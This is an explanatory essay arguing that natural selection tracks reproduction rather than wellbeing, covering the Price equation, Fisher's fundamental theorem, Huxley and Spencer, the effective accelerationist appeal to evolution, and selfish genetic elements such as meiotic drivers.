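# Why Natural Selection Favors Reproduction over Wellbeing, and What This Implies for Markets and AI

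## What selection, fitness and wellbeing mean

Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs when some heritable variants leave more copies of themselves than others. Charles Darwin set it out in 1859 to explain why living things look designed, and biologists have since applied it to genes and cells as well as whole organisms. Economists and technologists have used the same reasoning about firms and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began in 2022, makes an especially bold version of the argument. Its adherents want technology and markets to advance without central control, and they appeal to evolution to support their view that competition left to itself tends toward good outcomes.

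Whether evolution favors wellbeing depends on how the number of copies something leaves relates to how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Biologists and philosophers distinguish the two, though people often confuse them in everyday speech because a "fit" person is a healthy one.

### The conditions for selection

*The Units of Selection* (1970), by the geneticist Richard Lewontin, contains the best-known statement of what selection requires. Members of a population must differ from one another, those differences must go with different rates of survival and reproduction, and offspring must resemble their parents in those rates. Lewontin specifies no mechanism of inheritance, so traits can pass through genes, teaching or imitation, provided that the copy resembles the original. He also doesn't require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria grow in a flask with more broth than either can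 use, selection still occurs if one divides faster. Suppose the strains start in equal numbers, and one divides every twenty minutes and the other every thirty. After ten hours the first has doubled thirty times and the second twenty, so the faster strain outnumbers the slower by about a thousand to one.

The same arithmetic that applies to bacteria applies to a stretch of DNA that gets into more than its share of sperm, a line of cells that divides faster than its neighbors in the same body, and a bird that raises three chicks where others raise two. It also applies to a restaurant chain whose branches open further branches from the same manual, and to a program that people copy more often than its rivals. Biologists use the term "level of selection" for the kind of thing whose copying they are comparing.

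*Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (2024) describes a real example with programs, a population of neural networks that copy themselves with occasional errors. A network's accuracy at a classification task determines how many offspring it has, and copying errors leave some of those offspring unable to run as networks. As with a bird, a network's expected number of surviving offspring is its share of the births multiplied by the chance that a newborn copy works.

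Selection also acts on bare molecules. Lewontin reports experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA in a test tube with its chemical ingredients and an enzyme that copies it. Copying mistakes produced mutants, and some of them took over. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With that chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Without it, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had an advantage only when the inhibitor was present. RNA molecules have no wellbeing, so selection can run to completion without it.

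Lewontin's three conditions are a rough summary. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), calls them perhaps the most commonly cited version of the conditions for natural selection, then offers two new formulations. Lewontin describes a case in which large differences in reproduction produce no further change. When individuals carrying two different versions of a gene reproduce most, their offspring do not reliably inherit the combination, and the population settles into a stable mix of both versions.

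### Fitness

*Substitution load revisited* (2025) gives a typical definition of fitness in biology: an adult's absolute fitness is the expected number of its offspring that survive to adulthood, halved when each offspring has two parents. "Expected" means averaged over what might happen to such an individual, so identical twins have the same fitness even if lightning kills one of them before it breeds.

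To predict which variant will spread, geneticists usually need only relative fitness, which compares a variant with the rest of the population. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (2026) states the standard rule for organisms that reproduce without sex. If a variant makes up a proportion *p* of the population and has relative fitness *w*, and the population average is *w̄*, then its expected proportion in the next generation is

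*p′* = *p* × *w* / *w̄*.

If one variant leaves three surviving offspring per individual and its rival leaves two, and the first starts at 10 percent of the population, the average is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.1. The first variant's share then rises to 0.3 / 2.1, or about 14 percent, after one generation and to roughly 87 percent after ten. If the numbers were 0.9 and 0.6 instead, the first variant's share would rise just as fast because the ratio is the same, but neither variant would replace itself and the population would be heading for extinction.

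### Wellbeing

Philosophers use the word wellbeing for what is ultimately good *for* an individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* distinguishes this from other kinds of value with the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is good but not good for the painting. Wellbeing can also be negative, as in a life of unrelieved agony. Most philosophers who have considered the question apply the same account to other animals as to people.

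Theories of wellbeing fall into three main families. Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, measured each experience by its duration and intensity. The usual objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give anyone plugged into it whatever experiences they liked best. They could have the experience of writing a great novel, for example, while writing nothing. Many people would refuse the machine, and they take their refusal as a sign that something besides experience matters to them.

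Desire theorists agree with the refusers. They think a person's life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, and the would-be novelist wants to write a novel. Economists adopted this account partly because they can observe people's choices but not their pleasures. The account has trouble with desires that seem not worth having. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for more of it every morning, with a free and endless supply. Taking the drug would add a satisfied desire to every day, but hardly anyone thinks that is a reason to start. Desire theorists therefore tend to give priority to desires about the shape of a whole life, or to the desires a person would have if fully informed.

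The remaining family, objective list theories, holds that certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they bring pleasure or satisfy a desire. Critics find these lists high-handed. Perfectionists, who belong to this family, say the listed things are good for people because they perfect human nature.

None of these theories defines wellbeing by number of offspring. A man whose donated sperm has produced a hundred children he will never meet has enormous fitness, but a hedonist could not tell from this whether his life is cheerful or wretched. For a desire theorist, whether the children make his life better depends on whether he wanted them. An objective list may well include parenthood, but presumably because of the love and work of raising a child, which adoptive parents have and the donor lacks. Perfectionism comes closest to linking wellbeing with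 reproduction, since someone might hold that every organism's nature is to reproduce and that it flourishes by doing so. Aristotle, the ancestor of the view, instead held that the characteristic activity of human beings is reasoning. The reproductive version would also have to rate the donor's life a triumph even if he spent it in despair, which is a good reason to reject it.

Fitness and wellbeing are still connected, because selection shapes feelings according to their effects on reproduction. Food is pleasant and burns hurt, and animals that felt otherwise would have left fewer descendants. In *The Science of Well-Being* (2005), edited by Huppert, Baylis and Keverne, the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse describes happiness as one part of a mechanism that regulates behavior: "Happiness and unhappiness are not ends; they are means." How far feelings that aid reproduction also make for a good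 life is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between species and situations.

### Dawkins's thesis

The biologist Richard Dawkins argued in *God's Utility Function* (1995) that what living things in general maximize is the survival of DNA. He borrowed the term "utility function" from economics and used it to mean whatever someone is maximizing. He then asked what an engineer would infer if living things were artifacts of unknown purpose. A cheetah's teeth, legs and eyes suggest a designer bent on killing gazelles, but a gazelle's legs suggest a designer bent on starving cheetahs. Both designs make sense if the purpose is the survival of DNA, because killing gazelles helps preserve the DNA in cheetahs and escaping helps preserve the DNA in gazelles.

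For the animals themselves, Dawkins writes, "maximization of DNA survival is not a recipe for happiness." He imagines a gene that tranquilizes a gazelle just before the killing bite. The gene would spare the animal much terror and pain with almost no disadvantage. But it would spread only if gazelles that carried it left more copies of it, and a gazelle about to be killed will have no more offspring. Dawkins concludes that gazelles probably do die in horrible pain and fear.

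Dawkins claims that when a group does well out of selection, its welfare is "always a fortuitous consequence, not a primary drive." He allows that genes may spread by causing cooperation and even self-sacrifice, and he does not hold that selection produces misery as a rule. His claim is about what selection responds to, and it leaves open how often selection happens to benefit the group. An optimist about competition could therefore accept it and still argue that in markets such benefits are normal.

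### The accelerationist claim

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* gives at least the outline of such an argument. It was published in 2022 in the newsletter of Beff Jezos, a pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and one of the movement's founders. Verdon starts with a thermodynamic idea from the physicist Jeremy England called dissipative adaptation, which holds that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and convert it into entropy. Things that replicate do this faster as they multiply. Verdon therefore treats evolution as a special case of this physical tendency, and intelligence as a faster way of finding resources.

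Verdon then turns to states and corporations, which he calls "meta-organisms," wholes made of many agents. Under capitalism they compete for resources, which he says typically flow to those that are useful to civilization at large. He considers capitalism itself a form of intelligence. He cites Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which he glosses as the rule that average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, and infers that a society should keep its variety high. Central control, he argues, reduces variety. Regulators work from crude models of a chaotic system they can only partly observe, information decays on its way up a hierarchy, and corruption at the top spreads to everything below. He concludes that it is better to let the system adapt by itself. The *Notes* describe e/acc as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process" and as following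 the "will of the universe."

This argument combines a factual claim with a value claim. The factual claim is that competition among varied firms is better than a planner at finding what works. The points about ignorance and hierarchy are serious evidence for this, and people who aren't accelerationists can also think it is often true. The value claim is that what wins is good. Evidence for the factual claim doesn't support the value claim, because "what works" here means what obtains resources and grows.

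The word "utility" helps to obscure the gap between what competition favors and wellbeing. Economists commonly use it for the satisfaction of people's preferences, which on a desire theory is wellbeing. In the *Notes* it means whatever a civilization can capture from its surroundings and use for its own maintenance and growth. It is nearly a truism that competition finds utility in the second sense, but this doesn't show that it finds utility in the first. The thermodynamics doesn't show this either, since a forest fire converts free energy into entropy very fast without producing wellbeing.

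Verdon could reply that he values the growth of civilization and intelligence, no matter who enjoys or suffers it. Parts of the text read that way, such as the statement that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate." That position is consistent, and biology cannot refute it, but a person who accepts it no longer promises that competition will be good for people. One commenter on the post imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills her nutrients back into the soil. Elsewhere Verdon seems to want more. He assures the reader that there is no need to fear intelligent "zombies," systems that think without being conscious, because evolution would put them at a disadvantage. He offers no evidence for this, and even if it is true, it ensures only that the winners feel something, as gazelles do, and not that their lives go well.

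### Spencer and Huxley

The dispute is much older than the movement. In *Social Statics* (1851), the English philosopher Herbert Spencer argued that all evil comes from a poor match between a creature's constitution and its conditions. He thought that overtaxed faculties grow with use and idle ones shrink, so the mismatch must eventually disappear. "Progress, therefore, is not an accident, but a necessity," he wrote, and he considered the eventual perfection of humanity as certain as each person's death. Spencer was writing eight years before Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and his mechanism was exercise, which strengthens a blacksmith's arm, rather than selection. Selection doesn't support his conclusion either, because one creature's adaptation can worsen another's conditions, as a cheetah's does for the gazelle.

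T. H. Huxley, Darwin's most prominent defender, gave the classic argument against treating evolution as a moral guide in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. He traced the mistake to the phrase "survival of the fittest." "Fittest" suggests "best," which has a moral flavor, but what is fittest in nature depends on conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. Huxley also argued that evolution could not supply a standard for conduct, since the thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist does. He called evolution at large the "cosmic process" and concluded that a society makes ethical progress by combating it, not by imitating it.

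Huxley separated evolution and ethics too sharply. In an 1898 essay also titled *Evolution and Ethics*, the philosopher John Dewey pointed out that some of Huxley's own remarks in the lecture did not fit so complete an opposition. Huxley had said, for instance, that wolves could not hunt in packs without an understanding that they would not attack one another. This is a kind of restraint, and it arose among wolves without moral teaching. His better example was the dog, which also became a guardian through selection, though shepherds decided which dogs bred. He thought the intelligence that turned "the brother of the wolf" into a guardian of the flock ought to be able to do something about the savagery in civilized men.

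## What natural selection increases and what it leaves out

A shepherd who breeds only the gentlest dogs will get gentler puppies, though usually not quite as gentle as their parents. How far the average shifts depends on which dogs breed and how closely the puppies resemble them. In 1970, George Price published an equation that separates these two influences for any trait that animals can have more or less of. If wellbeing is such a trait, the equation also gives the conditions under which selection raises average wellbeing.

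### The Price equation

*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) shows that the derivation needs only bookkeeping. Each parent *i* makes up a share *qᵢ* of the population and has a trait value *zᵢ*, so the average trait value is the sum of *qᵢzᵢ* over all parents. The parent's relative fitness, *wᵢ*, is its number of offspring divided by the average number. The average of *w* is therefore 1, and the offspring of parent *i* make up a share *qᵢwᵢ* of the next generation. These offspring may differ from their parent by an average of Δ*zᵢ*, so their average trait value is *zᵢ* + Δ*zᵢ*.

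The new average is therefore

Σ *qᵢwᵢ*(*zᵢ* + Δ*zᵢ*) = Σ *qᵢwᵢzᵢ* + Σ *qᵢwᵢ*Δ*zᵢ*.

To find the change, subtract the old average, Σ *qᵢzᵢ*. Because *w* averages 1, the quantity Σ *qᵢwᵢzᵢ* − Σ *qᵢzᵢ* is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which is the definition of a covariance. Writing E for an average over all parents gives the Price equation:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).

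The covariance is the part of the change due to selection. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring, negative when they tend to have fewer, and zero when the trait and the number of offspring are uncorrelated. E(*w*Δ*z*) is the part due to transmission, which includes everything that makes offspring differ from their parents, such as mutation or a change in the weather.

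Like Lewontin's conditions, the derivation makes no mention of genes. It requires only that one can say which offspring came from which parent.

This generality has led some biologists to call the equation empty. Matthijs van Veelen and his colleagues compared it to the footballer's joke that the way to win is to score more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that a child learning football needs to know exactly that. The reply is fair as long as nobody treats the equation as evidence. Biologists still have to observe sparrows to find out whether contented ones raise more chicks than miserable ones.

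### The covariance test

Suppose that half the birds on an island are wary and half are placid. The wary birds worry all day and have a wellbeing of 4 on some scale, while the placid birds have 6. But hawks catch fewer of the wary birds, so wary birds raise three chicks each and placid birds raise two. If chicks are exactly like their parents, the next generation is 60 percent wary, and average wellbeing falls from 5 to 4.8. The covariance between relative fitness and wellbeing is −0.2, which accounts for the whole change.

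Suppose instead that wariness comes from upbringing, and the chicks of both kinds of bird grow up with an average wellbeing of 5. The wary birds still have more offspring, so the covariance is still −0.2, but the transmission term is now +0.2 and cancels it. Selection has a lasting effect only on the part of wellbeing that offspring inherit, so in any population it raises average wellbeing only to the extent that heritable wellbeing is associated with having more offspring.

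Gardner also writes the covariance as the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the line that best predicts relative fitness from the trait. If every bird had the same wellbeing, the variance would be zero and selection could not change wellbeing. If wellbeing varied but did not affect the number of chicks, the slope would be zero and selection would again have no effect on it. Dawkins's imaginary gene that tranquilizes a dying gazelle is an example of the second case.

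Natural selection can increase wellbeing even when wellbeing doesn't cause reproduction. A gene for resisting a gut parasite may make an animal both more comfortable and more fertile, and selection will then spread comfort as a side effect. But the link between comfort and fertility holds only for the conditions in which someone measured it, and it may disappear if the parasite dies out.

The test also covers only the effect of selection, and average wellbeing can rise even while selection lowers it. In the original example, if mild winters raised the wellbeing of every chick on the island by 1 point, the average would rise by only 0.8, because selection would still lower it by 0.2.

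### Fisher's fundamental theorem

Fitness is itself a trait, and in 1930, forty years before Price's equation, the geneticist and statistician Ronald Fisher published a theorem about how selection changes it. He called it the fundamental theorem of natural selection and compared it to the second law of thermodynamics. According to the theorem, the increase in mean fitness due to natural selection equals the additive genetic variance in fitness.

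"Additive" here means that each version of each gene counts for a fixed number of points, chosen so that an individual's total predicts its fitness as well as possible. The additive genetic variance is the variance of these totals. It leaves out luck, upbringing, and any effect that depends on a particular combination of genes.

Gardner (2017) derives the theorem from the Price equation in *The purpose of adaptation*. Fitness can be written as *w* = *g* + *e*, where *g* is the total of the points and *e* is the part of fitness that the points don't predict. Selection changes the average of *g* by Cov(*w*, *g*). Because the points are the best possible predictor, *e* has no covariance with *g*, so Cov(*w*, *g*) equals the variance of *g*. A variance is never negative, so the part of the change that Fisher attributed to selection is never a decrease.

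This version uses relative fitness. If fitness is instead the number of offspring per generation, the increase is the variance divided by mean fitness. In Fisher's own version, time is continuous, fitness is a growth rate, and the increase is the variance itself. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) works through this difference.

For decades most readers took Fisher's fundamental theorem as a claim that the mean fitness of a population always rises. Mathematicians then found models in which it fell, and many concluded that the theorem was wrong or held only in special cases. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, argued that they had misread it. The theorem covers only the part of the change in mean fitness that comes from changes in how common each gene is, with each gene's effect on fitness held at its starting value. Fisher attributed the rest of the change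 to the environment, in which he included climate, crowding, other species and even the other genes in the population.

On Price's reading, selection always improves a species' fitness for "the conditions that existed an instant earlier." But selection and other factors keep changing those conditions, so the improvements need not accumulate. He judged mean fitness "about as likely to decrease under natural selection as to increase."

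Fisher had good reason not to predict a steady rise. He measured fitness as birth rate minus death rate, so that zero means a population of constant size. A thousand animals whose numbers grew by only 1 percent per generation would have more than 10⁴⁶ descendants after ten thousand generations. Over the long run mean fitness has to stay near zero, or else the species dies out or buries the planet. Ten pages after the theorem, Fisher gave a formula for the total change, which Alan Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, has revived:

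d*M*/d*t* = *W* − *D* − *M*/*C*.

*M* is mean fitness, and *W*, the term that comes from the theorem, is the additive genetic variance. *D* is the rate at which a changing environment lowers fitness, and *M*/*C*, where *C* is a constant, is the effect of crowding. According to Steven Frank's *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026), Fisher insisted in 1941 that he had never written about the evolution of mean fitness.

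### A population of helpers

Selection can add to mean fitness in every generation while mean fitness falls. For example, suppose that in an asexual species, where offspring are copies of their parent, some individuals are helpers. Each helper gives up one offspring to do work that benefits everyone equally, including non-helpers. If *p* is the share of helpers, a helper has fitness 1 + 3*p* and a non-helper 2 + 3*p*.

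| Share of helpers | Fitness of a helper | Fitness of a non-helper | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.7 | 4.7 | 3.80 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.00 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.20 |
| None | – | 2.0 | 2.00 |

In a population that starts with 90 percent helpers, non-helpers are fitter than helpers by exactly 1, so the variance in fitness is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Dividing this by the mean fitness of 3.80 gives 0.024, the amount that selection adds to mean fitness in Fisher's accounting by making non-helpers more common.

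But the share of helpers has dropped from 90 percent to 87.6 percent, so there is less help. Each individual of either type loses three times that drop, or 0.071, in fitness. Mean fitness falls from 3.80 to 3.75.

The same thing happens in every later generation. Helpers fall to about 35 percent after ten generations and below 1 percent after eighteen. Selection makes a positive contribution at every step, but everyone ends up with a fitness of 2. Even the exploited helpers had 3.7 at the start. The outcome could be different if helpers mainly helped their own relatives, the case W. D. Hamilton's rule covers.

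### Whether selection maximizes anything

In 1932 the American geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as a population moving over a landscape whose height is mean fitness, with selection taking it uphill to the nearest peak. But the helpers go steadily downhill, because the fitness of each type depends on how common the types are, which biologists call frequency dependence.

Mean fitness can fall even when every genotype has a fixed fitness. In 1964 Patrick Moran built a model with two genes in which this happens and the population settles far from any fitness peak. Warren Ewens and Samuel Karlin later reached similar results. The decline occurs because sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes, so a gene that helped a parent may harm the child. The philosopher Jonathan Birch gives a simple example in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*. Every member of a population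 carries one copy each of gene versions A and B, which is the best combination. After a round of random mating, half the offspring will be AA or BB. If those have a fitness of 0.8 against 1 for AB, mean fitness drops from 1 to 0.9.

Grafen and Gardner, the best-known defenders of maximization, don't dispute any of this. They claim that selection produces individual organisms that look designed to maximize their own fitness, or their inclusive fitness, which also includes effects on relatives. Gardner argues from a case much like that of the helpers, in which selfish individuals do better than their neighbors and lower the population's mean fitness. Someone who expected individuals to act in their own reproductive interest would predict this outcome, but someone who expected mean fitness to rise would not. In his view, the population geneticists refuted only the idea that adaptation works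 for the good of the species.

Grafen adds that Fisher wanted a precise version of Darwin's idea that selection is an improving process. This requires isolating the part of the change due to selection, and Grafen complains that those who reject Fisher's method have offered no alternative.

Ewens accepts the mathematics but denies that Fisher isolated the effect of selection. When selection makes some genes more common, it often changes the effects of others, and Fisher attributes these changes to the environment. The loss of 0.071 among the helpers is an example, since selection alone caused it. The philosopher Samir Okasha has suggested that the theorem describes selection acting in a constant environment. Birch replies that this doesn't help in the disputed cases, where selection can't act without changing the environment in Fisher's broad sense.

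Birch also doubts that the claim holds for individuals. In regions with malaria, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene resist the disease, while people with two copies have severe anemia. Selection keeps the gene at a stable frequency, so people continue to be born with the anemia. He recommends looking for maximization under particular conditions rather than for a law that guarantees it everywhere.

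The two sides now disagree somewhat less. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, grant the technical difficulties but defend maximization as a practical framework for studying animals. Frank thinks the dispute over the theorem cannot be resolved, because it depends on whether one finds it useful to isolate a single force from the system it belongs to.

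Ewens is more convincing about causes, because if selection destroys the help on which everyone depends, it is responsible for the loss. Gardner is right that individual advantage better predicts what will spread. Neither position supports the hope that selection protects populations or the wellbeing of their members.

Two further forces can work against selection. The first is mutation. Most mutations that affect fitness lower it, so mutation reduces mean fitness while selection raises it. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) reviews a model in which a very fit type can lose to a less fit one if nearly all of the fitter type's mutant offspring do badly and the other type's mutants do almost as well as their parents. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest," and experiments with viruses have confirmed it. The second force is genetic drift, the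 effect of chance on which individuals leave offspring. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* (Van Cleve, 2023) recounts how studies of molecular evolution in the 1960s led biologists to the theory that selection affects many mutations only weakly and that drift mostly determines whether they spread or disappear.

### The accelerationist use of the theorem

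In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon calls the superiority of "higher variance marketplaces" a "byproduct" of Fisher's theorem. His summary of the theorem omits the words "ascribable to natural selection," without which the theorem is false in general. Price corrected this reading.

Among the helpers, greater variance makes mean fitness fall faster. Mean fitness falls each generation by exactly twice the variance divided by the mean. With 90 percent helpers, the variance is 0.09 and mean fitness falls by 0.047. With 50 percent, the variance is 0.25, the highest it can be, and mean fitness falls by 0.167. Whether firms are in the helpers' position depends on whether they gain by damaging something they all rely on, and a theorem about variance can't be used to determine that.

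Even if average fitness did rise, which for a firm means something like growth or the number of imitators, whether competition made people's lives better would depend on the covariance between a firm's growth and the good it does. A large variance in growth allows this covariance to be large, because the size of a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, but it doesn't make the covariance positive. Great variety among firms therefore lets competition change people's lives quickly, for better or worse.

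Selection also tends to reduce the variance it depends on. Harris notes that without mutation, mean fitness in the simplest model rises only until the best type already present has taken over. *Evolutionary Le Chatelier's Principle* (2026) gives a formula for traits, such as body size, that have a best value. One round of selection reduces the genetic variance from *G* to *G*/(1 + *κG*), where *κ* measures how sharply fitness falls away from the best value. If *G* is 1 and *κ* is 0.25, a fifth of the variance is gone in a generation. Verdon could answer that this is why a society should protect variety, but then something other than competition has to protect it. Mutation supplies new variants in living things. In a market, new firms have to supply them, and a firm that takes the whole market reduces variety just as a regulator does.

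Variation still helps a population adapt. Other things being equal, selection works faster when there is more heritable variation. In *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, John Baez (2021) proves a version of this that holds even when fitness depends on the makeup of the population. He shows that the variance in fitness equals the square of the speed at which the mix of types changes, on a suitable measure of speed. He concludes that variance may not cause progress "but it does cause change."

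Variation helps a population when its environment is changing. Grafen models a population whose best trait value keeps moving, as it might in a warming climate. The population lags behind this value by a distance that grows with the speed of the movement and shrinks as mutation supplies more variation. But variation also scatters individuals away from the best value. His equations imply that any mutation lowers the number of individuals a constant environment can support, while in a changing environment an intermediate amount is best, and that amount increases with the speed of change. If firms resemble this population, Verdon's advice to keep variety high is sound for an industry that is changing rapidly and much weaker for a stable one.

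## Genes that spread while harming their carriers

The helpers in the last section declined because they had fewer offspring than their neighbors. But a gene can spread even if its carriers have fewer offspring, provided that more than the usual share of those offspring inherit it. Biologists call a stretch of DNA a selfish genetic element if it increases its own transmission without helping its carrier, and often at the carrier's expense. "Selfish" refers only to this effect on transmission.

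### Fair inheritance and the ways around it

Mice, maize and people have two copies of each ordinary chromosome, one from each parent. Meiosis, the cell division that leads to eggs, sperm and spores, separates the copies, and each normally has a 50% chance of reaching a given offspring. Under this rule, a gene generally becomes more common only by helping its carrier or the carrier's relatives reproduce.

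Clark and Akera (2021), in *Unravelling the mystery of female meiotic drive*, sort the exceptions into three kinds. A piece of DNA may reduce the transmission of its competitors, copy itself more often than the cell divides, or move preferentially into the cells that become eggs or sperm. When the bias arises during the making of eggs, sperm or spores, biologists call it meiotic drive, and they call the DNA responsible a driver. (Some mutations gain even earlier, by making sperm-producing cells multiply faster.)

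Some drivers in fission yeast kill the spores that don't inherit them. A yeast cell that goes through meiosis makes four spores in one sac, and if the cell has a single copy of the driver *wtf13*, two of the four inherit it. The gene has two starting points, from which the cell makes two different proteins, a poison that spreads through the whole sac and an antidote that collects only inside the spores with the gene. The other two spores die because they lack the antidote. Bravo Núñez, Lange and Zanders (2018), in *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry*, stained the sacs with a dye that enters only dead spores. They found that 86 percent of the sacs held two dead spores and two living ones, and that 97 percent of the surviving spores carried *wtf13*.

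Without the poison, two of the four spores would still have carried the gene. The poison kills half the yeast's spores without giving the gene any more copies, but it raises the gene's share of the survivors. A gene spreads when its share of the population grows, even if its number of copies does not.

In house mice, a block of linked genes called the *t* haplotype has a similar effect on sperm. In a male with one copy, genes in the block disturb a protein that controls the tail in all his sperm. Sperm that carry the *t* haplotype also make a resistant version of the protein, which stays inside them and partly restores their swimming. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 90 and 100 percent of such a male's pups inherit the *t* haplotype. A male makes far more sperm than there are eggs to fertilize, so he can lose half of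 them and still father many pups. The *t* haplotype therefore gains extra copies as well as a larger share.

Some transposable elements spread by copying themselves. The cell transcribes the element into RNA, and an enzyme encoded by the element turns the RNA back into DNA, which inserts itself elsewhere in the genome. The original stays where it was, so the cell now has two copies, and if the cell gives rise to eggs or sperm, the offspring may inherit both. Other transposable elements cut themselves out and move. Ågren and Clark (2018) report in *Selfish genetic elements* that transposable elements make up 30 to 80 percent of the genome in many animals and plants. The Norway spruce has about as many genes as thale cress, a small weed, but its genome is some 100 times larger because it has accumulated so many transposable elements. Most insertions seem to be fairly harmless, but some disrupt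 important genes, and researchers have linked such insertions to hemophilia and cancer in people.

In female animals, only one product of meiosis becomes an egg, and the others usually disintegrate. A chromosome can therefore spread by landing on the egg's side more than half the time, without killing or extra copying. The bias can come from the centromere, the part of a chromosome where the cell attaches the fibers that pull chromosome pairs apart. In certain crosses between mouse strains, one chromosome of a pair has six to ten times as much of a repeated centromere sequence as its partner. The larger centromere attracts more of the proteins that loosen fibers. Fibers on the side away from the egg are already less stable, so a large centromere attached on that side tends to detach, and the pair flips over. Clark and Akera report that the larger centromere ends up facing the egg 62 percent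 of the time. A maize chromosome that spreads by a different mechanism gets into 83 percent of offspring.

Many B chromosomes, which are extra chromosomes that the organism can do without, also persist this way. About 15 percent of eukaryotic species (those whose cells have a nucleus) have them. The Swedish botanist Gunnar Östergren argued in 1945 that they need not help the plants that carry them: "They need only be useful to themselves." In one species of grasshopper, B chromosomes are associated with lower egg production.

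### How common a lethal driver can become

Suppose that embryos with two copies of a driver die, that carriers of one copy are healthy, and that these carriers, male or female, pass the driver to a share *k* of their offspring. Let *q* be its frequency among eggs and sperm. If mating is random, *q*² of the embryos receive two copies and die, and 2*q*(1 − *q*) receive one. The survivors are 1 − *q*² of the total, so the frequency among the next generation's eggs and sperm is

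*q′* = *k* × 2*q*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *q*²) = 2*kq* / (1 + *q*).

While the driver is rare, the denominator is close to 1 and the driver's frequency multiplies by about 2*k* each generation. The frequency stops changing when 1 + *q* = 2*k*, or *q* = 2*k* − 1. If *k* is 0.9, the driver settles at a frequency of 0.8, and 0.8², or 64 percent, of embryos die each generation.

The Price equation shows how the driver's frequency stays at 0.8. Embryo deaths reduce the frequency to 0.44 among adults, so the covariance between fitness and the driver is −0.36. Biased inheritance then adds 0.36 through the transmission term, which restores the frequency to 0.8. This accounting treats mice as the individuals. If one counts copies of the gene instead, the bias becomes part of selection, because some copies leave more copies than others.

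Drivers that do not kill can spread further. *How driving endonuclease genes can be used to combat pests* (Godfray, North and Burt, 2017) examines engineered drivers meant to suppress mosquitoes. In its equations, if having two copies reduces fitness by a fraction *s*, the driver reaches a frequency of (2*k* − 1)/*s*. When *s* is smaller than 2*k* − 1, the driver spreads to the entire population. With *k* at 0.9, a driver that halves the fitness of two-copy carriers would therefore spread to every mosquito and halve the fitness of them all.

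Even the lethal driver might not wipe out the population. Godfray and his colleagues cite an estimate from Nigeria that a female malaria mosquito leaves about nine daughters when mosquitoes are scarce. Losing 64 percent of them would still leave her more than three, so the population could carry the driver indefinitely.

The real *t* haplotype drives only in males, while females pass it on fairly. Putting *k* for fathers and one half for mothers into the same calculation gives the share of adults who carry one copy as 1 − √(1/*k* − 1). The toll is much lower:

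| Share of offspring that inherit the driver (*k*) | Embryos that die if both sexes drive | Embryos that die if only males drive |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4% | 1% |
| 75% | 25% | 7% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

The bottom row matches the limits in *Lethal gene drive selects inbreeding*, where a perfect lethal driver causes a 50 percent loss if it operates in one sex and certain extinction if it operates in both.

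If carrier males pass the *t* haplotype to 90 percent of their offspring, two-thirds of adult mice should be carriers, and the haplotype's frequency among adults should be 0.33. But *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* (Manser, Lindholm and colleagues, 2011) cites surveys of wild mice that found frequencies of only 0.05 to 0.15. At a frequency of 0.10, with random mating, fewer than 2 percent of embryos would die, so something other than embryo deaths must be keeping the haplotype rare.

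### What carriers lose

The harm to individual parents can still be large. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports that when both parents carry the *t* haplotype, their litters are about 40 percent smaller, with four pups instead of seven. This is close to the expected loss. If the father passes the haplotype to 90 percent of his offspring and the mother passes it to half, 45 percent of their embryos should inherit two copies and die. Scars in the mothers' wombs showed that as many embryos had implanted as in other matings, so the missing pups died before birth.

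These deaths plainly reduce fitness, but they are weaker evidence about wellbeing, because an embryo that dies early enough has probably never felt anything. The condition of living carriers is better evidence.

Bradshaw, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of meiotic drive*, measured such harm in Malaysian stalk-eyed flies. Some of these flies have an X chromosome that disables sperm carrying a Y, so males with it father only daughters. Flies with this chromosome had less efficient mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. They produced 28 percent more carbon dioxide at rest and ate 56 percent more food, apparently to compensate.

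Males and females were affected about equally, although the driver disables only sperm. Bradshaw and colleagues therefore attribute the damage mainly to other mutations on the same chromosome. Large stretches of this chromosome are inverted, so it rarely exchanges segments with a normal X. As a result, selection can't easily remove a harmful mutation while keeping the rest of the chromosome, and such mutations accumulate and spread with the driver. The mitochondrial tests used fewer than thirty flies, but their results agree with those of the larger respiration and feeding experiments.

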